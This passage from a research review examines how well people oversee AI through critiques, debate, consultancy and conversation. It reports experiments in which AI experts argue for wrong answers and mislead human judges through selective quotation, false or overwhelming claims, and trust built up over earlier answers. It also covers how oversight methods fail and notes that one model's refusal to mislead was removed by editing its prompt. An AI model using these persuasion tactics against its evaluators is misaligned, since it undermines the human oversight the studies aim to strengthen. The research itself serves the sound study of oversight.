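CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs, but more of its claims are false. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques, scoring them with a larger or smaller bonus for each extra comment, and choosing the best. They don't know which setting would be best for training.

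In the combined test, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. Their reviews were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, though more than purely human reviews. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the human-AI teams invented fewer problems than the model did at any setting.

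This is probably because the contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting a false comment makes a review more accurate, but it can't uncover a bug that CriticGPT missed. The contractors were good at checking comments but poor at finding bugs themselves, so the team caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer mistakes.

Newer models still show this trade-off. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals. The three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer. However, the human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

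Because all the code in both of McAleese's test sets contained a known bug, the tests can't show how often critiques would lead an evaluator to reject good code. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, measured this kind of error with three language models as judges of mathematical proofs. When the models first received AI-written summaries with lists of possible problems, the share of verdicts that wrongly accepted a flawed proof fell from 7.1% to 4.9%. But the share stricter than the human experts' verdict rose from 13.9% to 18.0%, and overall agreement with the experts did not improve. People may react differently, but a rater who gives lower marks after reading critiques might also have become stricter without becoming more accurate.

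### Critiques and right answers

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent human study for this comparison because it measured whether people chose the right answer. The participants were 32 graduates, mostly experienced data annotators, who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. Some people saw only the question, and others also read two answers from a Qwen2.5 model. A third group read the answers and two critiques, in which the same model compared the answers and reached its own conclusion. The last group also read two critiques of those critiques.

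| Percentage right | Maths, small model | Maths, large model | English, small model | English, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| With two AI answers | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| With critiques too | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| With critiques of critiques too | 54.7 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that layers of critique make human oversight effective. The table gives only weak support for this, because most of the improvement came from reading the two answers. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per cell, which would mean that people with answers alone got 159 of 256 right, people with critiques got 165, and people with the extra layer got 164. With critiques, people got five more questions right in one column and two fewer in another, which could easily be chance.

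Critiques did raise evaluators' confidence on mathematics questions. With the small model, it rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while evaluators got two more questions right. The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so the study doesn't cover errors that the model makes every time, which its critiques would be least likely to reveal.

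### Cheaper and safer than a conversation?

A critique takes little effort to produce, and the evaluator doesn't have to think of any questions. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten developers at a Swedish software company tried two versions of an AI assistant. One started with a review and then took follow-up questions, while the other only answered questions. Most of the developers preferred to start with a review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One wondered whether the question-only version had given him poor replies because of the way he had asked. The researchers collected opinions and did not measure accuracy.

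But critiques don't seem to save the evaluator time. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted flaws in short programs and had 29 developers review them without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a list of every planted flaw, which the developers believed an AI had written. Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A critique probably still takes the evaluator less time than a long chat.

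The argument for safety is that evaluators can check each written critique by itself. If CriticGPT writes that the path check is unsafe, the evaluator can test that claim with a folder called "/safedir2", without trusting CriticGPT about anything else. Someone can also screen critiques before the evaluator reads them. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), researchers sent reviewers AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews, but only if the feedback had passed a set of automatic tests. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback then revised their reviews. In a conversation, the replies depend on what the evaluator asks, so nobody can check them all in advance.

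This protects an evaluator from false critiques, but true ones could still mislead her if they are trivial and omit the serious flaw. Some critiques are also hard to check. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

Withholding the critic's overall verdict might reduce deference, as it did in the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity*. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts judged AI-written proofs. After several hundred proofs, they began to receive lists of possible gaps from OpenAI's o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with o4-mini's separate verdicts didn't change significantly, and the researchers concluded that the lists had not biased them.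 This is some evidence against simple deference, but judges who had stopped looking beyond the list might have agreed with o4-mini just as often.

### What the critic leaves out

An evaluator who doesn't understand a critique can't ask for an explanation. The contractors who lacked knowledge of a Python library may well have had this problem with some of CriticGPT's comments. McAleese and colleagues accept that a single critique may be much weaker than a procedure in which the model can explain itself, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that dialogue might be a better form of help. Neither study tested this. Letting evaluators ask follow-up questions, as the Swedish developers could after an AI review, would be a simple remedy, though it gives up some of the protection that screening provides.

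Omissions are harder to deal with because the evaluator may not know that anything is missing. In Tufano's experiment, GPT-4 overlooked a serious bug in a hexadecimal conversion program, which used base 8 instead of base 16. On average, GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws. Developers who started from these reviews identified a median of 50% of the flaws, the same as developers without help.

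This could mean that GPT-4 mostly found flaws the developers would have noticed anyway. Its reviews also narrowed their attention. Unaided developers commented on a combined 484 different lines of code, while developers given GPT-4's reviews commented on only 371, although the typical review covered about as many lines in both groups. Current models would miss fewer of the planted flaws, but an evaluator who checks only the lines the critic flagged will still miss the rest. A recent benchmark of AI code reviewers, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), cites the experiment as a warning against trusting such reviews too much.

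Evaluators who read the same critique are likely to miss the same things, which makes a majority vote less useful. In a tiny test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who shared an AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8.

Even a critic that makes many good points may miss what a person would have raised. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with human reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions, while about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. The two lists were largely complementary, so evaluators have reason to write their own before reading the critic's, as Tufano and colleagues also recommend. This order would keep the critique from influencing what the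 evaluator looks for, but she would have to do a full review and then check the critique too.

In a conversation, a human evaluator could ask whether there are further problems, which requires no special knowledge. But a critic model that detects a flaw but cannot state it may have no useful reply. Researchers could instead show her the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be flawed. If the estimate were high but no critique were convincing, she would have reason to keep looking, though she would have to take the estimate on trust.

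## Debates before human judges, with and without questions

An evaluator who reads a critique depends on one critic's choice of what to mention. In a debate, she hears two experts argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

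Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the evaluator, or judge, hears only one expert. They assign this expert an answer to defend, which is the right one half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the following procedure for debates:

1. The judge reads a question about a story and two possible answers, but not the story. She writes down how probable she thinks each answer is.
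2. Two debaters who have read the story write opening statements at the same time. Each may use 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software highlights these, so the judge knows that the words really are in the story.
3. The judge replies with questions or comments and updates her probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. She then either stops or asks for another round, in which the second debater can also respond to the first.

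Her score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability she assigns to the right answer and *t* is the number of times she continued. If she stops at 50%, she scores −1. If she stops at 90%, she scores about −0.15 if she is right and −3.3 if she is wrong. She therefore does best by reporting her uncertainty honestly and continuing only if she expects to learn something.

In consultancy, the judge and the single expert take turns as in debate. The expert may write twice as much as a debater, so the judge reads the same amount per round. The judge knows which answer the expert is defending but not whether it is right.

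Experiments can vary both the number of experts and whether the judge may ask questions. A debate or consultancy is interactive if the judge can question the experts and static if she only reads a finished transcript. An experiment that compares static debate, which has two experts, with interactive consultancy, which has one, changes both variables at once.

### Arguments that judges could only read

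The first experiments used fixed texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories from QuALITY, the set of long stories used in the 2022 chat experiment. The writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and added one to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

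The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could always look at the story during this time. In some tasks they also had the quotations for both answers, and in others they had the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate with the story and quotations, and the arguments gave no clear further benefit. Workers who said they read the quotations did better than those who said they didn't, but there was no such difference for the arguments.

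One question was about what showed that a space pilot was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in a fashionable bar would consider him a celebrity. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed to a banquet where the pilot got a gold watch, and quoted a line about how he would have preferred something more tangible. Both arguments sound reasonable, and neither writer addresses the other's argument.

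Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs this missing exchange, but their follow-up with two turns instead of one also found no gain. Another likely reason for the lack of gain is that the judges could search the story themselves, which left the advocates less to contribute. In later experiments with these stories, judges saw only what the experts quoted.

### Human debaters and questioning judges

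Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers. They also had GPT-4 play the experts. Judges could ask questions in all four conditions.

| Experts | Sessions | Judge right | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
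| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies, and the debates were 68% as long. The judge could ask questions in both formats, so her questions can't explain the gap in accuracy. The gap is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers began the consultancies about four months after the debates, with a partly different group of participants. Checks that partly controlled for such differences supported the result, but it still needed to be replicated.

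The researchers also read all the human-expert sessions in which the judge was wrong, about 25 in each format. A session could have several causes of error.

| Cause of the wrong judgment | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest expert | 52% | – |
| The honest expert failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 20% | 38% |
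| The dishonest expert exploited a mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

In consultancy, judges most often went wrong by failing to ask the right questions. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by quoting passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding the one that would have refuted it. To catch this, the judge had to ask for a passage she didn't know existed, whereas in a debate the opponent knows the story and can quote it.

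The errors in debates look easier to prevent. A third of them involved a judge who stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so a rule requiring one more round might have helped. The two best judges, both members of the research team, made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged.

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate had no advantage over consultancy, probably because GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges could often reject them without an opponent's help. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

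### The same judges with and without questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used better AI experts and varied the number of experts and the judge's role in the discussion. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. Sessions with one expert and sessions with two all had three rounds and at most 900 words.

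The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, selected for their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations. These 21 made 953 judgments on 47 questions, divided about equally among four formats:

| Format | Who questions the experts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | The same person | A person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
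| Interactive consultancy | The same person | A person |

Static consultancy was therefore not free of questions. A model asked them, and the human judge read the exchange afterwards.

| Percentage right | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Static debate | 88 | 76 |
| Interactive debate | 88 | Lower than static debate |

Model judges with access to the whole story scored 92.5%. By a published estimate, people who read the whole story score at least 89%, so judges of debates came close to matching them.

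Asking questions didn't make human judges of debates more accurate. This is one of the closest tests of what free conversation adds, because the same people judged the same questions with the same kind of expert, and the only difference was whether they could question the expert. The result surprised Khan and colleagues, since asking questions should let judges steer the debate towards what they are unsure about. On a larger set of 400 questions, model judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters.

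A likely explanation is that the opponent already does most of the useful questioning. The most common cause of human judges' errors, present in 67% of cases, was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. Only 5% involved a judge's concern that the honest debater failed to address. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence but can't say which passage she needs.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the judgments were split evenly, each format had about 240 of them, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to roughly six percentage points. Questioning was also limited, because a judge could usefully intervene only twice before the final round, far less often than participants in the 2022 chat experiment. She also couldn't reset the discussion or question a copy of a debater that had not seen the debater's later statements.

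The evidence on questioning a single expert is less clear. Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. Judges who asked their own questions in interactive sessions did about as well as judges who read GPT-4-Turbo's questions in static ones, with no significant difference between the two. The results don't show how judges would have done without any questions.

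With model judges, consultancy became more accurate as the number of rounds increased, while debate did not. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive in longer exchanges. Khan and colleagues think the questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. So questions may help more when the consultant has no opponent, though they are a poor substitute for one. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. When a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it.

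### Quotations, confidence and votes

Some of the benefit of debate may come from the quotations rather than the arguments. When Khan and colleagues tested this with model judges, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. Wrong answers became easier to defend when experts argued in their own words. The researchers did not run this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. These findings agree with Parrish's results and with the fact-checking experiments in which selected quotations helped raters more than the assistant's verdicts did.

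Debate in this setting depends on trustworthy quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to need an equivalent, such as sources, data or simulations that the judge can trust.

Judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right than in the 2022 chat experiment. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A company could accept those answers and send the rest to someone else. Combining up to six judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, at several times the cost.

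### When the experts become more persuasive

Training a model to win debates would reward it for persuading the judge, whether or not its answer is correct. Khan and colleagues imitated a small amount of this training by varying how many versions of each argument the experts could choose from. The selection used no information about which answer was correct.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. In debates, more persuasive models gained a larger advantage from defending the right answer. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness helped dishonest experts more than honest ones, possibly because earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers and left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

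A separate test with human judges gave some support, since debates were less accurate with the weaker models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as experts than with GPT-4-Turbo. Michael's results follow the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised debate accuracy from 78% to 84% and lowered consultancy accuracy from 80% to 74%, although neither change is large enough to be convincing by itself.

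If the pattern holds, how the two formats compare depends on the experts' skill. Tests with clumsy liars will make relying on a lone expert look safer than it would be if the expert were a better liar.

### Non-programmers judging code

A judge of these story debates lacks only the text and can understand any passage that an expert shows her. People overseeing a more capable AI system may not understand the evidence at all. Researchers at New York University tried to create this harder situation with computer code.

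The five judges hired for the study couldn't program and had previously judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. Judges could use a search engine and question the AI experts, of which there were two in a debate and one in a consultancy. Each of the two pilots had ten debates and ten consultancies. The experts were GPT-4-Turbo in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second.

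The dishonest experts were too easy to catch. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world". The correct answer was 0, but the consultant defending 1 claimed that the text met the condition metaphorically. In the second pilot, another consultant wrote that 14 was less than 5 and wouldn't explain why. Some judges also worked through the code themselves.

On harder functions, even the experts assigned the right answer made many mistakes, so a contradiction was no longer a reliable sign of a dishonest expert. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help when its instructions suggested misleading anyone, so the researchers had to remove that wording.

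The researchers dropped the project in this form. They did not treat the high accuracy in consultancies as evidence against debate, because the experiment required an expert who could fool a non-programmer, and they didn't have one. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on such short functions. Training that makes models reluctant to deceive would still be an obstacle, and the researchers suggested using models without that training.

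### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges on a subject they could already have strong beliefs about, unlike an unfamiliar science-fiction story. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that had been checked against journal articles, and recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims after three rounds of interactive discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources.

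| Percentage right, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges (448 sessions per format) | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy seemed to harm the mainstream group and help the sceptics, whose final scores did not differ significantly between the formats. The reported averages imply that only about 51 of the 68 people judged debates, so differences between participants may explain some of the gap.

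The overall figure for consultancy averages two large, opposite effects. With the published subgroups combined, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. Being able to ask questions didn't protect judges from being misled. Of those who were right at first and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, only 49% were still right at the end.

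In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported five experiments with a total of 507 human participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life". About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two specific statements, read one debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

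Among the 92 people who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) to 57.6% (53 right answers; p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% (41) to 48.8% (39). The groups are small enough that the difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started unusually low. If people were guessing both times, a group that began at 41% would tend to move up towards 50% without learning anything.

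The study is still useful because there was no hidden text for the experts to read or the judges to ask about. But the final score of 57.6% was far below the 88% in Khan's experiment, so most of debate's success with stories may not carry over to judging scientific claims. When the researchers tested another group on a related statement that the debate had not covered, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

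Combining several people's answers helped more. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not measurably improve accuracy further.

AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a company that replaces its human judges with a cheaper model can't assume that debate will help the model in the same way.

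### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Most of the case for debate rests on comparing it with a consultant who must defend a randomly assigned answer. In practice, nobody would ask an AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose its answer. Developers would train it to be as convincing as possible and accept whichever answer it chose to defend.

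Suppose, in a made-up example, that the judge believes a good argument for the truth 80% of the time and a good argument for a falsehood 60% of the time. If the expert's answer is assigned at random, she is right in 80% of the honest cases and 40% of the dishonest ones, or 60% overall. If the expert can choose which answer to defend, it will always argue for the truth, even if it cares only about convincing her, so accepting its choice gives the right answer every time. Roger therefore blames much of consultancy's poor performance on noise in the judge's decisions, and thinks open consultancy could sometimes beat debate.

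But if the falsehood is easier to defend, the same method always gives the wrong answer. Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 debate study, doubted that the truth has an advantage when a non-expert hears only one side. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either. In a debate, the judge would see both arguments and have to choose between them.

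Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant's answer at random so that judges would start with no information about which answer was right, as in a debate. If the consultant were usually right, a judge could score well just by agreeing with it. They describe consultancy as a worst case, in which training has rewarded the model for sounding truthful. A fairer comparison for practical use would let the expert choose its answer in both formats.

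Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made this comparison on nine sets of questions with AI models as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine, but assigned consultancy is easy to beat. Compared with no help, debate clearly improved accuracy only where the experts had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and other questions without a hidden text, it gave little or no benefit to judges weaker than the debaters.

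For the open versions, the researchers selected the sessions in which the expert defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text. On these questions, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate, because they usually agreed with the expert, and the expert was usually right. But when the expert had chosen wrongly, judges corrected it much more often in a debate. Which format is better therefore depends on how often the expert is wrong and how much its errors matter.

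In a discussion of the forum version of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger replied that he had never expected open consultancy to catch a model's honest mistakes, and that its purpose is to find out what the model believes. The experiment he most wants is to train a consultant to be convincing and then check whether it learns to defend answers it thinks are wrong. Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models, so they could not test this.

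Chatting with an ordinary assistant is much closer to open consultancy, since the assistant normally gives the answer it prefers. The human judges who scored 74% and 78% in consultancies were questioning an expert that was dishonest half of the time. This is closer to a test of how easily people can be manipulated, so the scores are not estimates of how well people do in a normal chat.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as the baseline from the start. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic also spoke and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct.

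The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In these pairs, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as without the critic. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone considering the method can easily test whether the critic recognises correct solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

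Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In preliminary tests with one of the models, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect either.

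## When the assistant tries to mislead

Judges who could question a lone expert still often accepted the wrong answers it defended. But the debate experiments mainly compare one expert with two, so they don't show whether conversation helps an assistant mislead. It might help because the assistant can respond to each doubt as it comes up, or hurt because every reply is another chance to write something the evaluator knows to be false. To find out, researchers have to compare a conversation with a single message that argues for the same answer.

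### Quiz-takers paid to be right

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured how much misleading advice lowers quiz scores. Of the 1,242 people they recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz-takers worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz-takers gave the answer the persuader had argued for.

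| Percentage right | Steered towards the right answer | Steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a person | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Chat with Claude | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against it. Someone who received both kinds of advice equally often would score about 69%, almost the same as without help, so overall accuracy would barely show the harm.

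When Claude argued for the right answer, quiz-takers chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 45.7% when it argued for a wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a log score that is higher when the truth has a bigger advantage. Claude scores 0.66 on it and the humans score 0.88. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, but its success depended less on being right.

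A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions had a similar result. People were 75.3% accurate on their own, 83.6% with truthful steering and 57.8% with deceptive steering.

As the quiz went on, quiz-takers' agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Quiz-takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). This is encouraging, but they could tell that Claude was misleading them only because they already knew many of the answers, and an evaluator facing a really hard question would know less.

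### Conversation against a single message

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared conversation with a one-line hint. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An AI assistant then advised each student on five of them, either in a chat of up to five minutes or by only stating that a certain answer was correct. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others, and half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always recommended the other answer.

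| Percentage who switched to the wrong answer | Chat, with feedback | Hint, with feedback | Chat, no feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right four times before | 67 | 25 | 38 | 19 |
| Assistant wrong four times before | 21 | 6 | 48 | 16 |

Overall, 42% gave up their correct answer after a chat and 17% after a hint. The hint contained no reasons, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from hearing an argument and how much from being able to discuss it.

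Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but it left them very vulnerable to one that had earned their trust. An assistant that misleads only when nobody can check its answers would look like the one in the top left cell. Evaluators should therefore be careful about what they infer from an assistant's good record on questions with known answers.

Two earlier experiments by the same team used questions on which students had little confidence in their own answers. When students got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them to accept its next answer, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. Whether that next answer was true made no significant difference. These students were closer to the position of an evaluator who can't judge an answer unaided.

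When students were confident, conversation may have favored true answers over false ones. In the early rounds of the third experiment, students who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. With hints, they switched 25% and 32% of the time. Conversation therefore made the assistant more persuasive whether it was right or wrong, but the increase was larger when it was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. Each student's assistant was also either always right or always wrong in these rounds, so trust built up over the rounds could explain part of the difference.

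*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with a stronger alternative, a 200-word persuasive message. Across three experiments, 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation or message. GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than by message (2.9 points on a 100-point scale), and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further (3.6 points). The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so they contained far more material than the message. There were also no correct answers to check political opinions against, so attitude change is only a proxy for an evaluator's errors. Someone who agrees more with a policy after a chat may have learned something true.

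Other comparisons have produced more mixed results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in three countries either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or turned over cards with equally one-sided information. On public policy and finance, chat had more influence than the cards on three of the four measures. On health, people who chatted with a model that was given a goal but not told to manipulate were less likely than card readers to strengthen their view.

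A randomised trial, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), found no significant difference between a chatbot and one short tailored message, although people spent much longer with the chatbot. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found interactive formats more persuasive than single messages after controlling for other features of the studies. Conversation is usually more persuasive, but not on every subject or with every chatbot.

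### What gives a conversation its influence

The best-supported explanation is the number of claims. In the 2025 political experiments, the most effective of eight instructions was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions 27% further than just telling the model to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell to 62%, from 78% under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

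Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by making the AI's replies shorter and slower. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made people wait a minute and a half for each reply, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. The conversations had as many turns as before, so the back-and-forth can't explain the drop. The restricted AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points, as much as champion debaters whom the researchers had coached.

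People's sense of whether a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). An evaluator who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check them all, and her impressions are apparently little help in choosing which ones to check.

Tailoring arguments with personal data matters less than people often fear. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about a person's views or background added only about 0.4 points. But in any conversation, a model can also tailor its answers to the objection a person has just raised, and none of these experiments removed that ability while keeping everything else the same.

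The evidence on rapport is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. But in the 2026 political study, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The evidence on confident tone is also mixed. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", while the AI systems in the 2026 study used fewer such words than people did and still outperformed them. Openly manipulative tactics may add little. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies that used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly increase influence.

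An assistant can also influence what the evaluator asks next. It might end a reply about *klaku* by offering to explain the sentence's grammar, and she might accept and never get to *krixa*. Nobody seems to have measured this effect with evaluators, but some evidence suggests that choosing her own questions is not enough protection. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to find out which one was deceiving them. They were right in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), where guessing would give 50%. Players who used all eight of their questions did no better, at 56.4%.

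### Misleading with separate answers

An assistant that can only answer isolated subquestions loses several of these advantages. It can't overwhelm one reader with dozens of claims, build on her trust from one reply to the next or adapt to her objections. This earlier argument for limited inputs is plausible, but no experiment here tested it with an assistant that was trying to mislead. Unlike an answer to an isolated subquestion, a 200-word message or a set of one-sided cards still presents a whole case to one person.

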